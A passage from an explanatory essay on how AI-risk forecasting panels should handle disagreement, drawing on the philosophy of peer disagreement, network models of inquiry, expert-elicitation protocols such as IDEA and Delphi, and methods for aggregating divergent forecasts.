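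| Stayed for good reasons | Has a specific answer to the opposing argument, and judges it alike whoever makes it | Private forecast matches the public one, and changes when an event named in advance occurs | First forecasts are about as accurate as the group's, or better |
| Stayed from bias | Finds the same argument weaker when an opponent makes it | Explains away events that they had agreed would count, or moves in private but not in public | Would have scored better by moving, repeatedly and in the same direction |

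## Should a panellist believe one thing and report another?

Even a panellist with no bias has to decide how much to change their forecast when an equally able person disagrees. Philosophers have argued about this for two decades, usually in terms of "epistemic peers", people who are equally likely to judge a question correctly. Conciliationists think peers who disagree should move toward each other's views, while defenders of steadfastness think at least one of them may largely keep their original view.

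### The case for moving

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends who judge horse races equally well watch a close finish and disagree about whether Horse A or Horse B won. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right, they could be just as confident in every later disagreement. After a hundred disagreements, that friend could conclude, without checking any results, that they had been right about 70 times and were the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that each friend should think the other equally likely to be right.

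Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports a similar view with the example of a restaurant bill. Two diners work out everyone's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. In the past, each has been right in half of their disagreements. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The diner can't use the $43 answer as evidence that the friend made a mistake, because that calculation is in dispute. Any reason to blame the friend has to be independent of it, such as the friend having drunk more wine.

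If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could ignore the answer. Christensen's explanation is that the diner has a very reliable check, that a share can't exceed the total, and no reason to think the friend used it. To an AI-risk skeptic at 0.1%, a forecast of 25% may seem as absurd as the $450 answer. But neither camp in the 2023 project had a check anywhere near as reliable as the diner's. Elga adds that if both people find the other's answer absurd, and each has been right equally often in past disagreements of that kind, they are again equally likely to be right.

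The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions, since some capable person disagrees with each one. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such questions. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann has reason to think Beth would probably get abortion wrong too. If Ann set aside her views on all these questions, she would have too little left to judge Beth by.

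This may be the best philosophical defence of the 2023 participants. They disagreed about AI, how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The defence works less well for experts in the XPT, who could judge the superforecasters by their scored records without relying on any opinion about AI. But an expert could doubt that accuracy on questions a year ahead is much evidence of accuracy about 2100. Elga also thinks his view requires people to defer far more than they usually do.

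### The case for standing firm

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that equal weighting discards the evidence the peers started with. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.3, and both misread it. One settles on 0.7 and the other on 0.9. They compare estimates and both adopt the average, 0.8. If the equal weight view were right, 0.8 would now be reasonable to believe, although neither person ever had a good reason to believe anything close to it.

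On Kelly's "total evidence view", what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and how others read it. Suppose one person correctly arrives at 0.2 and a peer mistakenly arrives at 0.8. The first should move up a little, and the second should come down a long way. So Kelly thinks other people's opinions should count, though he had taken a harder line in 2005. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues, who all independently reject it. The mathematician should become less confident even though the proof is sound.

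People can't tell from the inside which of them read the evidence correctly. Christensen imagines a diner who works out the bill correctly but then learns that 17 expert calculators all got a different answer. It would be grossly irrational for the diner to stay just as confident. Kelly can agree, because on his view opinions count for more as the number of independent peers grows. But a panellist who doesn't know whether they were right can't do much with the rule "move a little if you were right and a lot if you were wrong". Kelly may be right about what makes a belief reasonable without giving anyone a rule they can follow.

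Kelly also thinks the same evidence may support a range of opinions, in which case two people who differ slightly within that range could both keep their opinions. This might apply to AI risk, where one camp gave more weight to theory and the other to the usual pace of change. Christensen tests the idea with an example of two doctors. One thinks diagnosis A is 65% likely and the other 35%, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. The treatment for A is excruciating, and it seems wrong for the first doctor to order it while admitting that the colleague's opinion is equally well supported. Even if the evidence permits a range, opinions as far apart as 0.1% and 25% are unlikely to both fall within it.

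Weatherson (2013) raises a problem for conciliationists in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Since able philosophers reject the equal weight view, anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 AM that he was less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but suspected he was still "a bit more confident" than the view allowed.

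Elga and Kelly both think that the number of people who agree matters less if they did not form their opinions independently. Kelly borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Students who believe something because their teacher does may well be right, but their belief adds no evidence to the teacher's. Agreement among AI-risk experts would likewise count for less if they had learned their views from the same few writers.

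### When a community does better by disagreeing

A person who moves toward a peer's view may become more accurate while making the group less likely to find the truth. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from one another's experiments. The community was sometimes more reliable when its members knew less about their colleagues' results, though it took longer to reach an answer.

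A simplified version of the model shows why. Six doctors know that an old treatment works for half of patients. A new one works for either 40% or 60%, and the truth is 60%. Each doctor starts with some probability that the new treatment is the better one, and then repeats these steps:

1. Use the new treatment on the next ten patients if that probability is above 50%, and otherwise use the old one.
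2. Look at the results, including those of any colleagues one is in touch with.
3. Revise the probability by the rules of probability, and start again.

Suppose two of six doctors begin 70% confident that the new treatment is better and the other four begin at 40%, so only two try it. One of them cures three patients out of ten and the other cures five. Three cures are about five times as likely if the treatment works for 40% of patients as if it works for 60%, while five cures are equally likely either way. If all six doctors see both results, the two optimists fall to about 32% and the other four to about 12%. None of them uses the new treatment again, so they never learn that it was better.

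In a ring, each doctor sees only the results of the doctors on either side. If the optimists are opposite each other, the unlucky one still falls to 32% and stops using the new treatment. The other never sees the bad result, so stays at 70% and keeps using it. Since the new treatment really is better, later results will probably convince that doctor's neighbours, and then theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Epistemology* has an animation of two such six-person networks, one fully connected and one a ring. Both groups start with the same beliefs and get the same evidence, but only one discovers the truth.

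Strong initial beliefs can have the same effect, as Zollman (2009) found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. If the two optimists had started at 95%, seeing both results would have lowered their confidence only to about 79%, and both would have carried on. But disagreement helps Zollman's communities only if it eventually ends, and scientists who have extreme beliefs and also see little of one another's work may never agree. A doctor who started at 1% would need about six typical batches of results to reach 50%, and would see none if neither neighbour was using the treatment.

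*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that the advantage of sharing less disappears under some settings of the model. A real community usually can't tell which settings describe it. For example, if each doctor treated a thousand patients per round instead of ten, a good treatment would almost never look bad by chance, and sharing everything would be faster. The broader finding that a period of diversity improves inquiry does seem to hold across different models.

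The scientists in Zollman's model benefit from disagreeing because their beliefs determine which experiments they run. Forecasting panellists don't run experiments, so the model gives them little reason to keep their forecasts apart. The model fits the wider field better. If everyone worried about AI adopted the superforecasters' median, fewer people might build tests for dangerous capabilities, and the field could learn less about whether the worry was justified. But this is a reason for some people to keep working on the problem, which they could do without being confident that they are right.

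### Keeping two estimates

A panellist can avoid choosing between deferring and standing firm by keeping two estimates. Their independent impression is what they would believe if they ignored the fact that others disagree. Their all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others believe. Another person's argument can justify changing both estimates, but the fact that this person said 20% should change only the all-things-considered view.

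The estimate a panellist should report depends on how the listener will use it. A listener who plans to combine many people's forecasts needs independent impressions, but one who will consult a single adviser and then act needs that adviser's all-things-considered view, since the adviser may know of many opinions that the listener doesn't.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara, who are equally able, have independent impressions of 20%, 2% and 2% for some catastrophe. The mean is 8%. Now suppose they report in turn, and each reports only an all-things-considered view:

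| Forecaster | Independent impression | What they do | Reported forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | Reports first, having seen nobody else's forecast | 20% |
| Ben | 2% | Averages his impression with Ana's report | 11% |
| Cara | 2% | Averages her impression with both reports | 11% |

An organiser who averages the three reports gets 14%. Ana's impression has two thirds of the weight in that figure, Ben's two ninths and Cara's one ninth, only because Ana spoke first. Cara counted Ana twice, once directly and once through Ben, and the organiser then counts her again. If Ana takes the other two reports as support for her view, she will be treating an echo of her own opinion as new evidence.

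If all three had instead seen the impressions and moved to 8%, the organiser would still get 8% but could not tell that the panel had started with one high estimate and two low ones.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes facing this choice when the XPT's forecasts of AI extinction risk came out far below his own. On what he calls the Inside View, a person considers that the experts disagree with them, and if their intuition is still 33%, they believe 33%. On the Outside View, they consider people who reject expert opinion about vaccines or the moon landing. If they wish those people would defer to experts, they should be willing to defer too.

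One compromise Alexander considers is to act on the Outside View while keeping the Inside View estimate intact, so that other people don't "double-update" on it. He didn't quite follow it, since he moved his own estimate from 33% to 20–25%. Averaging the new figure with the XPT's medians would count the XPT twice, but he also published the original, so readers can use that instead.

Alexander also joked that the XPT's participants were poor role models for deference. The experts and superforecasters had seen each other's forecasts and refused to change their own, so anyone who deferred to them about how to handle disagreement would also refuse to change their forecast.

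The single forecasts from the XPT and the 2023 project could have been either independent impressions or all-things-considered views. If participants were reporting independent impressions, it would be good practice for them not to respond to the other side's numbers, though they should still have responded to its arguments. If they were reporting all-things-considered views, their unchanged forecasts imply that they gave their opponents almost no weight, which would be hard to defend.

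### Deferring in action but not in belief

A panellist can keep an independent estimate without acting on it alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases in which any one member of a group can do something that affects everybody. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

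Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1, and five people estimate its value with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action would do good. If each person acts on their own estimate, there is about a 58% chance that someone goes ahead. If the five vote and follow the majority, that chance falls to about 3%. This can happen without anyone being selfish or biased, because the person who acts is the one with the most optimistic error.

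Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias towards acting. They suggest three ways to do this. First, people can pool their information and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards. Second, they can adjust their beliefs to allow for the fact that others judged differently. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions and that everyone is rational, but real people rarely meet those conditions. Third, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", they can keep their beliefs and let the group decide what to do, by following existing laws and customs or by voting.

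A vote works best when the voters' errors are at least partly independent, so the group benefits if its members keep thinking for themselves. The principle also gives a panellist no reason to change a reported forecast. For example, a researcher could tell a panel that the risk is 25% and still decide against warning people by publishing a dangerous AI capability, if most colleagues who could publish it thought this would do more harm than good.

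One objection is that conformity would have prevented some valuable acts of defiance. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote could include people who aren't able to act themselves. They also accept that defiance may have done more good than harm in the past, when people were too deferential for other reasons. This concession matters because anyone applying the principle today has to judge whether their own group is too cautious or too reckless.

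### Can people keep the two estimates apart?

The proposal assumes that people can work out what they would think if they didn't know what others thought. In Elga's example, someone who knows the singer Jennifer Lopez personally and has also read about her in the tabloids can easily say what they think of her apart from the tabloids. But nobody can say what they would think of her setting aside the fact that the Earth exists, because too many of their other beliefs depend on it.

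After months of debate, a panellist can probably only partly separate their own view from other panellists' opinions. They may have read an argument more charitably because respected people accepted it, or stopped pursuing a doubt because nobody else shared it. A first-round forecast avoids this problem, but it also leaves out what the panellist later learned from good arguments, so it can't replace an up-to-date independent impression.

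The more serious danger is that a right to stand firm can protect dogmatism. Panellists who dislike an argument could say that they are keeping their impression independent for the good of the group. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* makes a similar complaint about steadfast philosophers, who often end up claiming some private evidence or insight that their opponents lack. Christensen quotes Peter van Inwagen, who admitted that people with opposing political views were at least as good as he was at evaluating the arguments, and supposed that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight".

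Kelly and Zollman give little support to a panellist who does not revise their belief at all. Kelly thinks that even the person who read the evidence correctly should usually move somewhat, and the scientists in Zollman's model keep revising their beliefs in response to every result they see. A panellist who keeps an independent impression should still respond to the other panellists' evidence and arguments, and should also give a second forecast that takes their opinions into account. If the organisers ask for both forecasts, a panellist whose two are always identical will have to explain why nobody else's opinion ever counts.

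## What pattern of updating should an ideal AI-risk panel show?

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, but the organisers of an AI-risk panel can check whether panellists change their forecasts when they should. On a good panel, some forecasts should change a lot and others hardly at all, and organisers can say beforehand which ones they expect to change.

### Which forecasts should change, and whose

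A forecast should change when the panellist learns a fact or argument they had not already taken into account, and change little when they hear a familiar argument again. To test this, organisers could list the main arguments on both sides before the debate and ask each panellist, in private, which ones they could explain to someone else. Panellists who move most after reading arguments that were new to them are probably learning. If they move just as much after reading arguments they already knew, they may be responding to how many people find those arguments convincing. In the 2026 Harvard audience, the people who had known least moved most, though they heard mainly one side.

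Less informed panellists should also move more than better informed ones, because their movement brings the panel's average closer to the truth, as it did in the RAND experiments. But no one on an AI-risk panel is the best informed on every subject. A machine-learning researcher probably knows more about how companies train AI systems, and a superforecaster probably knows more about how often predictions of rapid change have come true. Superforecasters should therefore move more on what AI will be able to do, and researchers more on how quickly societies adopt a technology. Panellists are bad at rating their own knowledge, so organisers could measure it with a short quiz on each subject. A camp that gave way on every subject, even those where it had scored higher, would probably be deferring to the other camp's status.

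Disagreement should shrink most on questions of fact. If panellists disagree about what the most expensive AI training run cost last year, one of them can show the others a reliable estimate, and their answers should converge. On a question that resolves next year, they can share facts but still have to guess, so their forecasts should converge less. Forecasts for 2100 may stay far apart, because much of the disagreement comes from how far people trust long theoretical arguments and how quickly they think the world changes, and a few weeks of discussion can't settle either.

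Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study disagreed about who was exposed to each risk and who should be responsible for dealing with it. Better evidence could in principle settle the first question, but the second depends largely on values. When estimating the severity of harm, the experts disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe, and for risks such as misaligned AI they had no historical record to guide them. If a panel's forecasts for 2100 converged as much as its answers about last year's spending, the organisers should suspect conformity, because the panellists could not have equally good evidence on both.

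When a crux resolves, the panellists who named it should change their forecasts within weeks, and by roughly as much as they said they would. They have already worked out what the event would mean, and a long delay would give them time to find reasons why it doesn't count. Some deviation is reasonable because real events come with unforeseen details. A panellist who had expected to go from 1% to 3% might go to 2% or 5%. If they stayed at 1% or jumped to 30%, they would need to explain why.

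Panellists shouldn't update on the size of a majority alone, since its members may all have learned their views from the same source. Organisers could ask panellists which people or writings first persuaded them, and share the answers along with the headcount.

Panellists should make most of their changes soon after they see new facts or arguments. If organisers run a fourth and a fifth round in which nobody offers any, the forecasts should stay about where they were. A panellist who expects to move further toward the median in the next round should move now, because a coherent forecast already includes any change the forecaster can foresee. Steady drift toward the median over many rounds therefore suggests pressure to conform more than learning.

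These expectations do not specify how much a panel's forecasts should move in total. A panel could meet all of them and still barely change its forecasts if its members already knew one another's arguments and no crux had resolved.

### A procedure for the panel

Organisers could use the procedure below to check whether a panel fits this pattern. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but experiments support several of its steps.

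1. Try out the questions on a few people who won't be on the panel, and ask them to explain what each question means.
2. Recruit panellists from separate professional and social networks, and divide them into groups of about five, with both camps in every group.
3. Have each panellist privately record a first-round forecast, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their reasons.
4. Have each panellist name their cruxes, with a probability for each event and the two forecasts they would hold if it happened and if it didn't.
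5. Let the groups exchange and discuss reasons with all the numbers removed. A facilitator who can see the forecasts steers each group toward the questions that divide it most.
6. Have each panellist privately revise their forecast.
7. Show everyone the forecasts from all the groups, and have each panellist privately record another figure that takes those opinions into account.
8. Publish all three sets of forecasts without names, and ask the panellists again at fixed intervals and whenever a crux resolves.

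Suppose a panellist gives 20% in step 3, 15% in step 6 and 9% in step 7. The arguments lowered their forecast by 5 percentage points, and other people's opinions lowered it by another 6. Anyone combining the panel's forecasts should use the 15%, which is the panellist's independent impression after hearing the arguments. A minister who can consult only this panellist should ask for the 9%.

The groups discuss reasons before numbers because, in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, people who saw only reasons made fewer but better changes. The groups are small and separate because of an auditorium experiment by Navajas and colleagues. Averaging the revised answers of people who had each talked in a different group gave an error 26% lower than averaging those of the same number of people from whole groups of five.

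Hiding the numbers has a drawback. Panellists whose forecasts are 200 times higher than everyone else's have good reason to recheck them, but in this procedure they wouldn't learn of the gap until step 7. Panellists may also be able to guess the numbers from the reasons, since few people who call extinction "quite likely" would put it at 0.1%.

Most of these steps resemble the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Organisers recruit a diverse group of experts, who study the problem independently and give private, anonymous estimates. The experts then see the group's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and make second anonymous estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically.

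The facilitator of an IDEA panel doesn't try to make the experts agree. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they need not reach consensus or even change their first estimates. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, recommend both Delphi and IDEA to reduce biases such as forced consensus. In the four-step question format, experts give the lowest value they find plausible, the highest, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Considering both ends of the range should make them less overconfident.

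IDEA differs from the eight steps above mainly in that the experts see one another's estimates before they talk. They give only one revised estimate, so the organisers can't tell whether the arguments or the numbers changed it. IDEA also doesn't require anyone to register cruxes, but it is quicker, which matters when experts have little time.

There is some evidence that IDEA works on ordinary forecasts. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used it to predict geopolitical events and report that it performed well against the alternatives they compared it with. Those events resolved soon enough to check the forecasts, so the case for using IDEA on extinction by 2100 rests on an analogy with shorter-range questions.

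### How far have recent AI-risk panels moved?

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI systems would help cybercriminals. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware if it had a language model that could solve a given hacking puzzle. The experts were told that the group's chance without AI was 25%. The study used five puzzles of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read the material and make an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2.5 minutes to revise it.

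The published estimates come from seven experts in two separate groups, and five of the seven estimated all five puzzles. There are 29 pairs of first and revised estimates. In 25 of these, the expert moved by 5 percentage points or less, including 10 in which the expert didn't move at all. The median change was 1 point. The largest change, from 75% to 30%, came on the first puzzle. It probably corrected a misreading of the question, since Murray and colleagues say that some experts interpreted the early questions differently from others.

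The table gives each group's average estimate before and after discussion.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B | Gap after discussion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% | 34 |

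Within each group, estimates that differed at first always ended up closer together. The gap between the groups grew from 1 point on the easiest puzzle to 34 on the hardest, because each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought puzzles are isolated tasks and real malware development is much messier, so the same model would help only a little.

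The experts influenced one another more than the changes of a point or two suggest. One member of Group B, explaining their first estimate for the last puzzle, wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. Although this was a first estimate, discussion of the previous four puzzles had already influenced it. Organisers who want independent first-round forecasts should collect all of them before any discussion begins.

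If everyone had been in one group, they might have settled on either argument, or halfway between, and readers would not have learned that experts disagree about what such puzzles show. But each group had only two or three people by the end, so the gap could also reflect who happened to be in which group.

In a larger study with nine cybersecurity experts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) looked at whether experts gave wider ranges of plausible values when their estimates were further from the group's average. They calculated a correlation for each expert, where 1 would mean that the range always widened with distance from the group and 0 that the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts took account of disagreement much more than others.

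This test adds to the expected pattern because panellists who have good reasons to keep their best guess can still respond to capable opponents by becoming less sure of it. If a skeptic in the 2023 project had stayed at 0.1% but raised their highest plausible value from 1% to 10%, the debate would have affected them without changing their best guess. The test isn't conclusive, because it treats the experts as equally well informed. Someone who knows something the others don't can reasonably be confident in a forecast far from the group's.

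Saeri and colleagues ran their much larger Delphi study from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They then saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction.

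The main text of that study gives the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds. Any movement would be hard to interpret anyway, because Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of the later rounds. This saved the experts time, but it also made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Organisers who want to measure updating should leave the answer boxes empty and show panellists their old answers only after they have given new ones. They could also fill in the earlier answers for a random half of the panel to measure the effect.

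Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve the disagreements their study exposed. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience in 2023 gives little reason to expect this for extinction risk, but adversarial collaboration could help with risks for which the two sides can agree on a test.

### Few experts, and help from AI systems

A sceptic of such panels could object that AI risk has few experts and that they know one another. Recruitment figures support the first point. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its larger study, and nine accepted. Saeri and colleagues reached far more people, but partly by asking participants to nominate colleagues, who probably share some of their opinions.

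Adding more people from the same circle does little good. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, 272 experts are equivalent to only about 9.7 independent forecasters. Organisers would do better to keep the panel small and look for people who learned about AI from different sources, such as engineers in other industries, historians of technology and researchers in countries that the AI-safety community rarely recruits from. Such people might know less about AI, but they would be less likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else.

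Language models are not yet a good substitute for missing experts. In their larger study, Murray and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also differed from one another less than the humans did. Because they all came from one model, their errors are probably highly correlated, and a panel would gain little from having five of them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which is about using language models for this kind of estimation, cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings of future scenarios agreed only moderately with people's.

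A model might be more useful for organising an argument. Barbara Mellers, who had co-led the Good Judgment Project, tried this with Yuan and colleagues on a dispute in psychology, reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). The two sides disagreed about whether people who overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture do so even more when the same group is a minority in their own community. The researchers used language models to extract each side's claims, identify the central disagreements and propose experiments. They refined the proposals into two experiments and registered the designs in advance. People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

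This does not show that the AI made the difference, because Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with an adversarial collaboration that had no AI help. The camps had also received new data from a test they both helped design, and AI-risk panellists cannot get such data for a question about 2100. A model could still help AI-risk panels by listing every claim that two camps have made in eight weeks of written debate and picking out where they contradict each other, which would take a person a long time. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. In a debate about whether AI systems are dangerous, some participants would have reason to doubt its impartiality, so both camps should check the model's summaries before anyone relies on them.

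### Can anyone score a forecast for 2100?

Forecasters usually improve by learning when they were wrong, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time for that. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published a few months before the XPT began, proposed two partial substitutes for this feedback. One is a set of early indicators, each related to the distant outcome but as unrelated as possible to the others. The other is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. Teams could learn within days how well they had predicted another team's forecast for 25 years ahead.

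Karger and colleagues argue that random assignment and careful rules can make honest work the best strategy in reciprocal scoring. The method may seem to share the fault of the newspaper competition John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. But if both teams study the evidence and each expects the other to do the same, a team's best guess at the other's median is its own best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues accept that other strategies could also be stable. Members of both teams might collude, or everyone might guess a familiar figure with little effort because they expect everyone else to. The organisers' rules have to make such strategies impractical or unattractive.

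Whether reciprocal scoring rewards convergence depends on what the organisers ask. Suppose a panellist believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared error in predicting that median, answering 20% will probably incur a penalty of 0.18², or about 0.03, and answering 2% will probably incur none, so they will answer 2%. If the organisers treat this answer as the panellist's own forecast, the panel will seem to have converged although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers can avoid this by asking for the panellist's own forecast separately and paying only for the prediction of the other team's median.

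Reciprocal scoring still gives people little reason to look for unusual evidence, which is the kind a panel most needs. Someone who has found a strong argument that nobody else knows gains nothing from using it in their prediction unless they expect the other team to find it too. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying separately for new arguments and showing them to both teams before the teams make their predictions. The XPT did part of this by paying bonuses for persuasive rationales.

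Reciprocal scoring may work better as a check on understanding. Organisers could make each camp a team and pay it for accurately predicting the other camp's median on each question, so neither camp would have to change its own forecasts to earn the money. If the skeptics could predict the concerned camp's answers to 30 questions and still kept their own forecasts, misunderstanding would be unlikely to explain the disagreement.

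Karger and colleagues themselves recommend treating such scores cautiously, as imperfect proxies for accuracy. They also suggest training panellists in simulated worlds, where they can practise judging probabilities below 1% and telling stable systems from ones that could slip out of control. This could help in the AI-risk debate because the two camps disagree about which kind of system the world is. Feedback from a simulation would at least show who tends to mistake one kind for the other, though not which kind the real world is.

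### Combining two camps that did not move

If the camps still disagree, someone has to decide what to do with two very different answers. The 2023 project's final medians were 0.12% and 20%, and their mean is 10.06%.

Another common method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 0.0012. To take the geometric mean of two odds, we multiply them and take the square root:

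√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. This is the halfway point on a scale of ratios. It is about 14 times the skeptics' odds, and the concerned camp's odds are about 14 times higher again.

The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks only one camp understands the situation and gives each a 50% chance of being that camp. The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks both camps are trying to read the same evidence, and that each camp's odds are as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

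The methods respond very differently to tiny forecasts, as the table shows.

| Method | Skeptics at 0.12%, concerned at 20% | Skeptics at 0.0012%, concerned at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.06% | 10.00% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | 0.17% |

When the skeptics' forecast falls by a factor of 100, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of ten. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero. This sensitivity to small forecasts is a serious weakness when nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities reliably.

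One advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same forecast whether the camps update on news before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose both camps learn something that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each camp's odds triple and so do the pooled odds, which raises the combined forecast from 1.7% to 4.9%. The plain mean gives 25% if the forecasts are combined first and 22% if each camp updates first.

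Some forecasting organisers go further and push the combined forecast away from 50%, toward 0 or 1. This is justified when each forecaster has evidence that the others lack, as with the doctors whose tests were right 70% of the time. If two of them have positive results from separate tests, each will say 70% and their average will be 70%, but the two results together support 84%. If both were looking at the same result, 70% would be correct, and raising it would count one piece of evidence twice.

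AI-risk panellists who have spent weeks reading the same background material and one another's arguments are closer to the doctors with one shared result. Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction when an event is rare. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and different pieces of evidence raise each of them to 20%. Their combined evidence supports about 36%, but a formula that pushes everything below 50% toward zero would give less than 20%. Squaring the pooled odds of the two 2023 camps would give 0.03%, which is lower than either camp's median.

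Organisers should publish the camps' forecasts separately when the choice of aggregation method could change a reader's decision. In 2023 the mean is nearly six times the geometric mean of odds, and neither figure is typical of either camp. A single aggregate is more reasonable when the forecasts form one cluster. They did so on whether AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, and any sensible method gives about 89% for that question.

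### Reporting ignorance as well as probability

Organisers could also ask panellists for something other than a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that a probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in a star, the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars, but this would hide how little they knew about the other three.

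For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so claim to know everything relevant. They might instead mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, keeping the same one-to-three ratio between the first two numbers but admitting almost complete ignorance.

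Lohn thinks that some of the disagreement about AI risk may come from imprecise terms, which the third number could help test. If members of both 2023 camps gave a large third number, it would suggest that they mostly agree about how little they know but base their forecasts on different things, the skeptics on the usual pace of change and the concerned on theory. If the skeptics were instead highly certain that no catastrophe would happen, the disagreement would be as deep as the forecasts suggest.

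Combining the answers is harder. Lohn shows how an analyst who trusts an expert only 30% can multiply the expert's certainties for and against an event by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance. Doing this to both camps' final medians gives the skeptics about 0.0004 for catastrophe, 0.2996 against it and 0.7 as ignorance, and the concerned camp 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. Dempster's rule, the standard method for combining these, multiplies the two camps' numbers together, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. The result is a Belief in catastrophe of about 4% and a Plausibility of about 54%.

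This range depends heavily on the 30%, which is only an illustration. If we trusted both camps completely, the same rule would give 0.03%, the figure we got by squaring the pooled odds. Dempster's rule also treats the camps as independent sources, so the share of ignorance falls from 70% to about 50% just because there are two of them. Lohn's three questions seem more useful for finding out what panellists mean than for calculating a joint answer.

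### When policymakers want one number

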